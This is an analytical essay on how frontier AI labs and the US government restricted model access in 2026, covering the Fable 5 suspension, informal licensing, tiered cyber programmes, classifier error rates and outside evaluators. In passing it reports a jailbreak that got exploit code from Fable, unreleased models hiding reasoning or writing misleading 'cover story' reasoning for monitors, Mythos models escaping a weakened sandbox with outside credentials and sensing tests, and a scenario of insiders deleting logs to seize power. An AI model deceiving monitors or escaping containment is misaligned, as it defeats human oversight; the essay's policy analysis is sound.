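Anthropic's conduct since then has been better than this reasoning might suggest. It delayed training its next model, although it no longer had a general promise to pause. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly refused its Superalignment team's requests while its public promise was in force. A promise is therefore a fairly poor guide to what a company will do. Outsiders can still hold a company to a promise if it is clear enough for them to tell when the company has broken it, whereas the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

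Employees at frontier labs who have direct knowledge of unreleased models fear that executives will choose profits over safety, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

### The missing figures

No frontier lab appears to have published how many people work on safety in total or what share of its computing power they use. The available figures cover small parts of the work. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years.

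A count of the safety team would also miss much of a company's safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals need large efforts across different departments, and the 150 product engineers would probably not have appeared in any count of safety staff. But a broad definition of safety work would include work that also has commercial value. Training Kestrel to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A lab that counted all such training as safety work could double its reported safety budget without changing what anyone did.

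Records of particular decisions would be more useful than a single total. Suppose two labs each report spending 10% of their computing power on safety. At one, the safety team gets nearly everything it asks for, and managers have postponed three launches at its request. At the other, managers refuse most of the safety team's requests and have never moved a launch date. To distinguish the two, outsiders would need to know how often each lab refuses requests from its safety team compared with requests from other teams, and how often a request for more testing time delays a release.

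The public record of these decisions is also lopsided. A lab has good reasons to announce that it delayed a model for safety, but few to disclose that it refused its safety team's request for a delay. The public learned of the refusals at OpenAI only after Leike resigned and his colleagues talked to a reporter. The delays of 2026 therefore show that safety work can take priority over a product, but not how often it does.

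## Who gains power when access is restricted?

Whoever decides which people lose access to a model and which people keep it gains some power over both groups. Altman and the supporters of open weights mostly worry about labs having this power, but the US government used it twice in two weeks in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday evening about a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the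 government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent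 the order.

Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its first statement, it said the technique had found a few minor flaws that people already knew about. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

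If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the order did little to hinder attackers. But the evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose to consult. The administration's defenders also complained about how the company had responded to the warning. According to David Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government then acted "reluctantly". A regulator can reasonably care how a company handles a weak warning, because the next one may be serious, but a company can't do much about a warning that doesn't specify the threat.

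The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The restriction lasted less than three weeks but gave the government a larger role in Anthropic's future releases.

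It also changed who got help first. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign, when it announced Fable's return. A foreign water company that had joined Glasswing to protect its pumps might have had to wait while an American bank used Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had chosen its partners by how many people an attack on them could harm, which doesn't depend on nationality.

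### The GPT-5.6 preview

The Information reported that on 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. According to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Axios's source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

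OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. However, when OpenAI tested the model on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

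Accounts differ on how much say the government had over who could use the preview. Axios described the partners as government-approved, and others reported that officials were approving customers one by one. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Showing officials a list is formally very different from letting them veto names, but the difference was probably small in practice because the government had just forced a competitor's best product off the market.

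OpenAI objected to making the process a "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. On 7 July, after further testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced that the models would launch publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

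Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. Yet in June an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. One person familiar with the order against Anthropic called it a "de-facto licensing regime", and Lee (2026) is titled *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

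An informal system can give officials more power than a licensing law would. A law would have to specify what tests a model must pass, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Without one, a lab has to guess what officials want, and it has little to show a court if they treat a competitor better. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, also wants clear rules because it is hard to build a business around "a moving target". But if the rules relied on fixed benchmarks, labs could train their models to pass them.

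### What the government gained

By the end of June, David Sacks was warning against restrictions on the best American models. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to favour innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two weeks earlier, he had defended the Fable order against Anthropic. The positions are compatible, because he had said the order responded to one flaw and would end once Anthropic repaired it, while the administration restricted GPT-5.6 before anyone had reported a comparable flaw. But the order he thought justified also made the next request much harder to refuse.

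The episode also tests an argument Sacks made in 2025, when he wrote that five American companies were competing vigorously on frontier models. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he argued that competing models spread power, so fears of one model dominating looked far-fetched. Competition did help in June, because people who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude. But having several labs in one country protects customers much less from that government's decisions than from one company's, because all five companies are subject to the same government, which restricted two of them within a fortnight.

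The Stimson Center worries that officials could use safety measures to punish companies they dislike. It notes that the Fable order followed a public clash between the administration and Anthropic over military use of Claude. The timing may suggest a political motive, but Amazon's report gives a non-political explanation, and OpenAI also faced a restriction even though it had promised to defer to elected governments. Whatever the motive for the order was, Stimson is right that outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one if officials don't have to publish their reasons.

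The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* suggests that an increasingly authoritarian government might want to shape how models describe the world. No reporting on the June restrictions suggests that officials asked for this. But a company waiting for approval of its product would find such a request harder to refuse, and the public might never hear of it.

Stimson argues that the order showed other countries that Washington could cut off American AI at will, which may push them towards Chinese models. If it does, a restriction meant to preserve American control could reduce American influence in the long run.

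In August the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". According to Fortune (2026), Baker took this to mean that only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use extremely powerful AI. The quotation is second-hand, and Anthropic has not published any proposal for such an arrangement. But access to Mythos 5 worked roughly this way in late June, although Anthropic had not asked for the government to be involved.

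### Should the next models leave the labs at all?

In the summer, the debate was about who should get finished models and when, but by November some people close to the labs doubted that the public should ever get the next ones. On 24 November, Axios published a report by Mills based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The interviewees said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

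According to these sources, people at the companies and in the wider research community were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Under one variant, the companies would still offer outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others thought researchers could still fix the problems.

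All of this rests on unnamed sources. Axios describes them as inside and outside the companies, but doesn't say how many were employees or how many favoured each option. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The account fits what the companies have said publicly, since Altman held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests and Anthropic paused its general releases of frontier models. The claims about hidden reasoning are harder to assess because only people with access to the models can check them. Mills also mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This is evidence that unreleased models are very capable, but not that they are hard to control.

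An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it.

The three options would also distribute power differently. A lab that used its best model only internally would have all the benefits and could decide alone what to do with them. Selling narrower products would share some of the benefits, but the lab would choose which industries got help and in what form. Ending training would stop the lab's advantage from growing, but the lab would still have the powerful models it had already built. Someone who fears both loss of control and concentrated power therefore has good reason to prefer ending training, and to want outside checks on how the lab uses the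 models it keeps.

Politicians responded mainly by demanding oversight. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the worried employees and that Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the following year "absolutely indefensible." The Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous to release.

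### An advantage nobody outside can check

Suppose Kestrel's owner decides the model is too dangerous for anyone else to use but keeps using it. Its engineers would learn about flaws in competitors' software before the competitors did, and its lawyers and lobbyists would get better advice than their opponents. Even without bad intentions, the company would gain influence by doing its ordinary work with a tool nobody else had.

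A worse possibility is that a few people in the company use Kestrel to seize power. Someone who wanted to break into an election authority's computers used to need a team of skilled hackers, any of whom could refuse or tell a journalist. With Kestrel, they might need only the few people who can switch off its safeguards and delete the logs, so fewer people could expose the plan. People with inside knowledge have alerted the public before, when they told a reporter that OpenAI had refused its Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

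This is speculative, and no public evidence suggests that a lab has tried it. A good hacking model also wouldn't be enough to govern a country, because soldiers, judges and officials could refuse to cooperate. But the risk grows as models do more of the work that used to require people's consent. Giving chosen partners access helps a little, since they would know what Kestrel can do, but they wouldn't see what its owner did with it.

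Withholding a model can also increase a lab's lead. Suppose Kestrel's owner is three months ahead of its closest competitor and uses Kestrel to double the speed of its research. In the three months the competitor needs to catch up with Kestrel, the owner does research that would previously have taken six months, so its lead doubles to six months' worth of research. If the competitor could have rented Kestrel from the start, both would have worked twice as fast and the lead would have stayed at three months' worth. If Kestrel made research only 10% faster, the lead would grow to 3.3 months' worth. Outsiders would have trouble telling how much Kestrel was speeding up the owner's research.

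In this example, Amodei's proposed waiting period would greatly limit the gap's growth. If the owner had to wait 60 days before using Kestrel to build its successor, the gap would grow to about four months' worth instead of six, and a 90-day wait would keep it at three. But someone outside the company would have to be able to see how its researchers were using Kestrel during the wait.

Outsiders can learn what Kestrel can do even if it isn't released to the public. Anthropic published a long report on Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and it could have let independent testers verify every claim. Conversely, a lab could release a good public model while saying nothing about a much better one that it used internally. Disclosure and outside inspection therefore address the worry about hidden advantages more directly than public access does, but neither takes away the power that those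 advantages give the lab.

### A commercial reason to keep models internal

A lab might stop offering its best models for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz makes the commercial case in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. A lab with a long lead can rent out its model at a high markup. When several labs are roughly tied, models become cheap and the profit comes from products built on them. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, with a narrow lead, and that their best strategy may be to keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build products that nobody else can.

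Suppose a lab has an AI model, Kestrel, that can write an accounting program in a week. The lab could charge software companies to use Kestrel, and dozens of them would release competing programs. Or the lab could keep Kestrel to itself, write the best accounting program and take the customers. The public would still get something useful, but the companies that once rented the lab's models would have to compete with the lab using weaker ones.

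Kantrowitz calls the scenario unlikely. It would probably destroy the labs' income from selling access to models just as they prepared to sell shares. Altman also disavowed the idea, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), argues that labs earn their best margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is costly. He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

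Ball's argument is a good reason to think labs won't want to restrict sales to a few partners for long. It is less effective against Kantrowitz's scenario, because a lab could still find plenty of customers for its data centres by selling its accounting program worldwide, without letting anyone use Kestrel directly.

The narrower products that Axios's sources described in November would look much like the ones Kantrowitz predicted. A lab worried about safety and a lab worried about profits could adopt the same policy, and both could call it caution. Outsiders might learn something about a lab's motive from how it handled a demonstrably safe model, since safety would be a poor explanation for refusing to rent that model out.

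### Does broad access spread power?

Opponents of restriction often assume that people gain power when they get access to AI. In one sense this is plainly true. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can deal with a landlord better with a good model to ask about the lease, and it doesn't matter much that the landlord can use the same model.

In a direct contest, though, the outcome depends on how much AI each side can use. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person with $20 to spend can buy about 670,000 tokens, while a company with $20 million can buy about 670 billion. Both have the same terms of access, but the company can do a million times as much searching for flaws, testing advertisements or preparing legal arguments. Extra tokens bring diminishing returns, so it won't be a million times as successful. The contest is still very unequal, and equal access could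 make it more so if the richer side previously lacked enough skilled staff to use its money.

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that both camps ignore ownership. It compares the July letter on open weights with Pacing the Frontier, the letter from lab employees, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. The first would spread AI through the economy, and the second would have governments help manage the most advanced models. Under either approach, the article argues, everyone would depend on AI while a few companies owned the most powerful systems and helped write the rules for them. It says both letters assume that development will continue, that public institutions will pay for and adopt AI, and that private companies will keep owning it.

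This criticism also applies to open weights. People who download a model don't have to rely on the company that trained it, but they still need chips and cloud services to run it on a large scale. Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. All four signed the open-weights letter. Governments and large companies also have the private records and specialists needed to adapt a model, so they could use it to monitor people more closely than those people could monitor them. And publishing a model doesn't give a say in its development to the workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label its training data and screen disturbing material.

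These objections show that access is not the same as control, but access may still have value. Truthout accepts that open weights could give researchers in poorer countries some independence and help them adapt models to local languages. It also accepts that nobody can recall a published model, so its criticism of corporate ownership isn't an argument for publishing every model.

Public ownership of the models would not be enough to spread power either. If the government had owned Fable 5 in June, it could have withdrawn the model without sending anyone a letter. People would also need to be able to find out what officials were doing with the models and remove officials who misused them. Truthout asks whether the public has any right to limit or refuse AI, and that right would need the same protections whether a company or a ministry owned the model.

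Stimson prefers repairing software to restricting models. Repairs have the advantage of protecting people without requiring anyone to decide who deserves access, but they work mainly against cyberattacks and do little about a lab that uses a better model to gain influence over markets or politicians.

### Institutions between secrecy and release

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), the academics Parth Asawa and Joseph E. Gonzalez say they think the debate offers a false choice between unsafe models and concentrated power. They accept both that frontier models could help people attack software or make biological weapons and that a few unelected people should not control such an important technology. They think polarisation has kept people from imagining an arrangement that addresses both concerns.

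Asawa and Gonzalez argue that governments depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the labs. They also point out that the same safety argument can both protect the public and hinder competitors, though they don't accuse the labs of bad faith. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, while warning against taking the comparison too far. The details of the weapons were secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. Asawa and Gonzalez think the situation with AI is worse in this respect, because fewer and fewer outsiders know how the best models work.

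Outside evaluations don't fully solve this, in their view, because the labs still decide who tests a model, what testers can examine and how much they can publish. Open weights don't solve it either, because frontier models are too expensive for most groups to train, and governments that restrict hosted models with safeguards are unlikely to allow equally powerful open models without them. Weaker open models would be safer but would leave the labs' power intact.

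Asawa and Gonzalez propose new non-profit institutions that would do frontier research, train scientists and advise governments. Trusted researchers might study a model's internals in a secure setting, and the lab could not choose them or cut them off. The institutions would not have to publish weights or every trade secret. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether it is safe, and with patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work.

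The Fable order shows how such an institution could help. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Amazon's report showed anything older models couldn't do. A neutral group with access to Fable 5 could probably have found out within a day or so by giving GPT-5.5 the same task. The government might then have decided against suspending the model, or had better evidence for suspending it.

The institutions would be difficult to fund. Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, philanthropists and industry to fund them permanently, so that they don't come to need commercial investors, as labs that began with similar aims did. But researchers at an institution that got most of its chips from one lab might hesitate to criticise that lab, and a government that provided most of the funding could apply similar pressure. Mixed funding would reduce this danger as long as no single funder could close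 the institution by withdrawing.

An institution doing frontier research would also have its own powerful models. If it built something like Kestrel, it would have to decide who could use the model, and people left out could reasonably ask who had chosen the decision-makers.

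## Can access be tiered so that both goals are met?

The owner of a model like Kestrel has to decide who can use it, but can give different users different versions. A hospital's security testers may need exploits every day, while a clerk who wants help with a rota has no use for them. The leading labs now try to serve both by putting different safeguards around the same model and checking the identity of people who want fewer safeguards.

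### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is the public version. Classifiers screen requests to it, and a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line answers those in restricted categories. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in software, but requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or scan programs without their source code go to Opus. Requests about life sciences research also go to Opus, though Fable answers ordinary medical questions.

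Most users lose little under tiered access. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a smaller gap for the November versions on a test of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. But these scores are averages over many kinds of task, and a virologist whose questions all go to Opus loses far more than the average gap.

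At first only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Since October, security workers have been able to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Defense Access loosens the safeguards for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals with a paid plan, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access adds exploit writing and authorised attacks, but only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each. Specialized Access, also for organisations only, covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Life scientists apply to a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the government.

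Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can also run Mythos 5.2 inside a product called Claude Security, without joining the programme. The product scans their code and suggests patches, so they get much of the defensive benefit without general use of the model.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

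OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to the public with standard safeguards, which allow work such as code review and patching but block advanced cyber requests. Its Daybreak programme loosens these safeguards for approved users, in two tiers. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws, and Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development.

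Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have Red as an exception. Applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. When deciding whom to approve, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

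Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on Astra unless the user belongs to an organisation with Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the user needs Red itself. A volunteer who maintains software for hospital records can apply to Anthropic for a less restricted version of its best cyber model, but has no regular way to get the equivalent from OpenAI. On this point, Anthropic is more generous to individuals than OpenAI, despite its reputation for restricting access and OpenAI's argument for putting AI in everyone's hands.

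### Gemini 4 Argon

Google at first restricted access to the whole model rather than to some of its abilities. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, only vetted cybersecurity partners and Google's own staff could use it. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reported that thousands of employees were already using it. Google planned to give paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers access next, but Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that the company had given no date.

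The partners came through the Fairwind Program, which serves Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and ethical record before deciding. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes no route for individuals. Members get early access to advanced models and to CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code. They may give Google's cyber model only to their own security teams and must track how employees use it.

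Google's staged release of Argon made people with no interest in security wait too. An accountant who wanted to check a spreadsheet couldn't use Argon on the first day, but she could have used Fable 5.1 immediately. Google's approach limits public access more, but it depends less on classifiers that can tell an attacker from a defender.

### Why classifiers aren't enough

Suppose people send Kestrel a million cyber requests, and 1% of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would catch 9,500 malicious requests and block 49,500 legitimate ones. These rates are invented, but they show how a classifier that sounds accurate can still annoy many legitimate users.

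| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Allowed | 500 | 940,500 |

The share of blocked requests that are malicious is

9,500 / (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%.

About five out of six blocked requests are legitimate, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. The lab could loosen the classifier until it blocked only 1% of legitimate requests, or 9,900. But if the looser version caught only 80% of malicious requests, 2,000 would get through instead of 500.

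Users have complained about this problem. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards.

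Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives the closest published figure: Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This differs from the 5% in the example because it covers sessions of every kind. Most of those sessions probably had nothing to do with security, so the rate for a security engineer could be much higher.

Anthropic has since reported large improvements. It estimated that Fable 5.1 would produce about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its programming tool, and in early tests of Fable 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about another 60%. If the two measurements were comparable, the total reduction would be about 84%. However, part of the first reduction came from changing the rules to let Fable look for flaws. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the earlier ones, but it has published much clearer numbers on blocks than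 on the attacks that get through.

Identity checks let a lab relax the classifier only for verified users. Suppose these users send 40% of Kestrel's legitimate requests but only 1% of the malicious ones, and the lab switches the classifier off for them. The lab would then wrongly block 29,700 legitimate requests instead of 49,500, but 595 malicious requests would get through instead of 500. Loosening the classifier for everyone let through 1,500 extra malicious requests, so verification is a much better option for a lab mainly worried about attacks.

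Identity checks also make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. If each request has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A lab can close the account after a few blocked attempts, but that achieves little if the attacker can open another in a minute. Requiring a passport to open an account makes this more difficult, because a new passport is harder to get than a new email address.

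The trade-off would get much worse if criminals took over verified accounts. One stolen Kestrel account could send more malicious requests in a night than all the dishonest applicants who passed verification. This risk explains some of the programmes' more tedious requirements. Organisations with Defense Access, for example, must replace their API keys, the passwords that let software reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing.

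### Whom the checks exclude

A seventeen-year-old who is good at finding bugs can't join Daybreak, and someone who can only afford a free account can't join either company's programme. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym may not want to show a passport to a company they might later criticise. The requirements are also harder for small organisations to meet. Anthropic will consider a testing firm with no accreditation or published discovery for Red Team Access only if the firm has been in business for a year and employs at least two certified testers.

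Cost is the easiest of these barriers to lower, though subsidies don't help an applicant who fails the identity check. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

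Other applicants are at a disadvantage because of where they are or whom they serve. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible, but an honest and competent hospital security team could still be refused because of its country's laws.

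Many small hospitals have no security team and rely on a contractor. Approval for Anthropic's programme covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a contractor needs further approval, which takes about a week, to work for clients. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak members to use their access for customers, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Even a review of a few days is too slow for a hospital that has just discovered an intruder. Labs could reduce this problem by approving incident-response firms in advance, so that a hospital could call one that already had access.

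These exclusions matter more when more defenders are left out. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He was probably too dismissive, since one repair to Linux also protects people outside Project Glasswing. But his point applies well to software that a hospital wrote for itself, because nobody else will check it.

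### Evaluators inside the labs

Tiers control what customers can ask a model to do, so they don't protect anyone from a model that misbehaves during training or testing. Fable and Mythos, for example, share an underlying model, so any tendency that training gives one is also present in the other, however many classifiers surround it.

Before releasing the 5.2 versions, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep software away from other systems. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate is a large improvement but still amounts to more than 50 cases. Both 5.2 versions also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which Help Net Security says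 makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed and Altman agreed to admit could help here because they would see how a model behaves before the lab prepares it for customers. They would need transcripts from training and internal use, permission to question staff, and enough computing power to run their own tests. They would also need the right to publish unfavourable findings, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

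This arrangement is only partly in place. Apollo Research's team of six will be inside OpenAI for only four months. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. These tests are useful, but testing a nearly finished model can't reveal everything that happened during months of training.

Six people also can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write. They would have to rely on the lab's monitoring software to find the suspicious parts, so one of their first jobs should be to test that software, perhaps by planting examples of bad behaviour and seeing whether it flags them. An evaluator who finds a problem still can't stop a training run without help from the company or a regulator.

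### Protected access for independent researchers

Embedded evaluators will mostly investigate questions that they and the lab already think are important. A university researcher might want to test something else, such as whether Kestrel gives worse security advice in Swahili. To test this properly, she might need a version without the public safeguards, and perhaps access to the model's activations, as in the research on emergent misalignment.

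A researcher would also need protection from the lab. Testing a model's safeguards can look exactly like attacking them, so the lab would have to promise not to close her account or sue her for research within agreed rules. It would also have to let her publish once it has had reasonable time to fix a dangerous fault. And, as Asawa and Gonzalez propose, the lab shouldn't choose which researchers qualify.

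The labs' trusted access programmes provide only a small part of this. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but it is meant to help them study other software, and it relaxes safeguards only for cybersecurity. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. By default, it also retains users' data to monitor for misuse. This makes sense for catching criminals but is awkward for a researcher studying Anthropic.

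A secure research service could solve some of these problems. Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. If an independent institution ran the service, it could keep the records of the experiments while the lab protected its model. The lab would still have to provide the model and keep it up to date, since a study of last year's Kestrel may reveal little about this year's version.

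### Tiers for open weights

Özcan and colleagues apply a similar idea to publishing models in *Beyond the Binary*, proposing that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Developers could still publish most models. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. They compare this with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive data under security rules. Some models might be too dangerous even for this limited release.

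The proposal needs common thresholds and tests, which AI safety institutes would develop with specialists in fields such as biology. No such standard is in general use. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic thought its closed model Opus 4 might help people make dangerous weapons, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The example shows that two companies can apply very different standards to models of similar ability. It doesn't show that DeepSeek was reckless, because those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk.

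Restricted downloads have a further problem, because every recipient is a possible leak. Suppose a lab sends Kestrel's weights to 200 universities, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of letting them escape. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 20 universities it would be about 18%. A leak from a medical database is also serious, but a leaked copy of Kestrel could help criminals attack people who had nothing to do with the research. A sandbox is therefore safer than a download for the most dangerous models, unless researchers find a way to build safeguards into the weights.

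Several groups are working on such safeguards. One approach tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and another encrypts its weights so that only people with a key can modify it. Özcan and colleagues say these methods are still at an early stage. They also warn that fine-tuning a model for harmless reasons can accidentally weaken its safety training, so even a trustworthy laboratory could make its copy less safe.

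### Which conflicts tiering eases

Tiering eases the conflict between broad access and preventing misuse more than any other measure. The public can use nearly everything Fable does well, while someone who wants exploits has to pass a check or defeat the safeguards. This is clearly better than withholding the whole model for a year or giving everyone its most dangerous abilities on the first day. The benefit lasts only until a comparable open model appears, and anyone who steals the weights can ignore the tiers. But a temporary restriction is much easier to justify when it affects a small share of requests.

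Tiering eases the competition for resources in one way and adds to it in another. A lab can sell the public version while its safeguards team continues to work, so it needn't choose between revenue and restricting the dangerous abilities. But its staff have to read the applications, investigate flagged accounts and test several sets of safeguards. Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are already taking longer than planned because of high demand.

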